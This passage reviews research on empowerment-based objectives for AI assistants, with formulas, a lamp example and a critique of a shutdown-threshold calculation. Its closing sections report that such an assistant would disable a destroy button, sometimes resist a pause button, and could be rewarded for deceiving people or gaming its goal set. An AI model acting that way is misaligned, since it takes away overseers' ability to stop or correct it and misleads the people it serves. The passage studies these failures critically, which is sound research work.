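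Maximising the user's empowerment harmed bystanders in up to 56 percent of layouts, but in every comparison it did less damage than inferring the user's goal. The difference was clear only when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because their movements interfered with the user's route. The empowerment-maximising assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it gained less by stopping them. It may have done less damage because of that assumption rather than because of a general advantage of empowerment.

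In a further test with 110 layouts, the researchers rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Maximising the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The joint objective also significantly reduced the user's reward, so somebody has to decide how much each person counts. The assistant must also know what actions every bystander can take.

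### Measuring power by goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, address several of these problems with a different measure of power. They start with a set of goals that a person might have, without trying to find out which one the person actually has. For each goal $g$, the assistant uses a model of human behaviour to estimate $C_g$, the discounted probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it. The person's power is

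$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

A person who can reliably attain any of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits, as with empowerment. The exponent $\zeta$, which must be greater than 1, makes reliable control count for more than several weak chances. Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$. The next table applies this to a lamp whose owner may want it on or off and presses the matching button. The table leaves out the discount and counts only the lamp's state after the press.

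| Lamp | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-based power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The buttons always work | 1 | 1 |
| The buttons work nine times in ten | 0.531 | 0.70 |
| The buttons are dead and the lamp is random | 0 | −1 |
| The buttons do the opposite nine times in ten, and the owner doesn't know | 0.531 | −5.64 |

The goal-based measure detects the reversed buttons because it models what the owner would actually press. It would also detect that a person doesn't know the code to a safe. On the toggle board, it gives the doors a higher score if the four rooms are the only goals.

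Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, prove how this measure relates to empowerment. For $N$ goals that exclude one another and are equally likely,

$$B \;\le\; \text{goal revelation} \;\le\; \text{directed information} \;\le\; \text{empowerment},$$

where empowerment counts whole paths and $B$ is a minimum that rises with goal-based power:

$$B = \log_2 N - h(e) - e \log_2(N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{I}}{N}.$$

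The proof uses an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever goal they attained. This guess is wrong with probability at most $e$. If $e$ exceeds the error rate of random guessing, $B$ is zero. For the interface that works 90 percent of the time, with $\zeta = 1$, $e$ is 0.1 and $B$ is 0.531 bits. After the swap, $B$ is zero. So people who can attain their goals must have influence, but the board and the swapped interface show that people can have influence without being able to attain their goals.

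To see how far the quantities agree in ordinary cases, the researchers divided their 50,000 random one-step situations into 1,000 environments with 50 states each. The inequalities always held, and $B$ averaged 0.274 bits. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8 percent of environments. Picking one of the 50 states at random would match only 2 percent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. On average, the state with the highest $B$ had more goal revelation than 96 percent of states. But every outcome in these environments was a possible goal and no connections were swapped, so the simulation excluded both problems that make the measures diverge.

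Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a minimum for goal revelation that a company could estimate from its system's usage records. The estimate requires the share of sessions in which people attained their goal, $\bar P$, and the average number of possible goals that a session satisfied, $\bar K$. With 10 possible goals, $\bar P = 0.8$ and $\bar K = 1.5$, people reveal at least 1.51 bits about their goals. If nobody attains their goal ($\bar P = 0$) and the other values are unchanged, the minimum is still 0.23 bits, so a company would also have to check the success rate. They recommend using the minimum only for monitoring, because a system trained to raise it could learn to distort it.

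### What a goal-based assistant would do

To deal with more than one person, Heitzig and Potham combine everybody's power in a way that gives most weight to those with the least:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

With $\xi = 1$, no gain to a user who already has one bit can make up for taking a bystander's only bit. With $\xi = 3$, even gains to seven such users can't make up for it. The full objective also accounts for later times and penalises uncertainty. The assistant chooses higher-scoring actions more often but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure will inevitably miss some aspects of power.

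In small mathematical examples where a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the resulting assistant asks for confirmation once before doing something irreversible. Asking once raises the discounted chance of the right result from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking a second time lowers it slightly. In these examples, the assistant also commits in advance to how it will respond, which makes it easier for people to plan.

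Some of the other results are less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham say the assistant will not overwhelm people with choices, and they give a formula for the best number of options on a menu. With $\zeta = 2$, however, people choose the wrong option from a menu of this length almost half the time. A larger $\zeta$ would shorten the menu.

Choosing the possible goals is a more basic difficulty. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could avoid this choice by treating every state of the world as a possible goal. On the toggle board, this would bring back the original problem. The person can reach 64 states with the switches and 5 with the doors, so without a discount the board again scores higher, at 6 bits to 2.32. A designer has to exclude the pointless settings, which requires some knowledge of what people care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant could also game the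 choice of goals.

The measure could also reward the assistant for deceiving people if false beliefs about one another would help them coordinate. The assistant might share research that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham list these possibilities, as did *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal. They suggest a penalty for misleading people about how others will behave. No one has tested any of this outside small models yet, and they call for independent researchers to look for failures.

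The incentive to avoid shutdown also returns, because a destroyed assistant can't help anyone. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the assistant can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, it disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to use it or would lose too much help while the assistant is paused. In their simulation, where the assistant's help is worth 10 bits, the assistant keeps the pause button if the person presses it less than about one time in 11.

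The calculation behind this threshold doesn't match the paper's definitions. It scores a person with $y$ bits of power as $y^{-\xi\eta}$, but the definitions give $2^{-\xi\eta y}$, where $\eta$ controls how strongly the assistant avoids periods of low power. With the corrected score and $\xi\eta = 1$, the assistant keeps the button only if the person would press it less than about once in 1,000 times. If the assistant's help is worth 3 bits, the threshold is about once in seven.

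Heitzig and Potham note that the assistant resists being paused only when resisting increases total human power, and they leave open whether that is undesirable. But the assistant estimates this total with its own model of the world and its people. If the model overestimates how useful the assistant is, the assistant has more reason to disable the button just when people have more reason to pause it.
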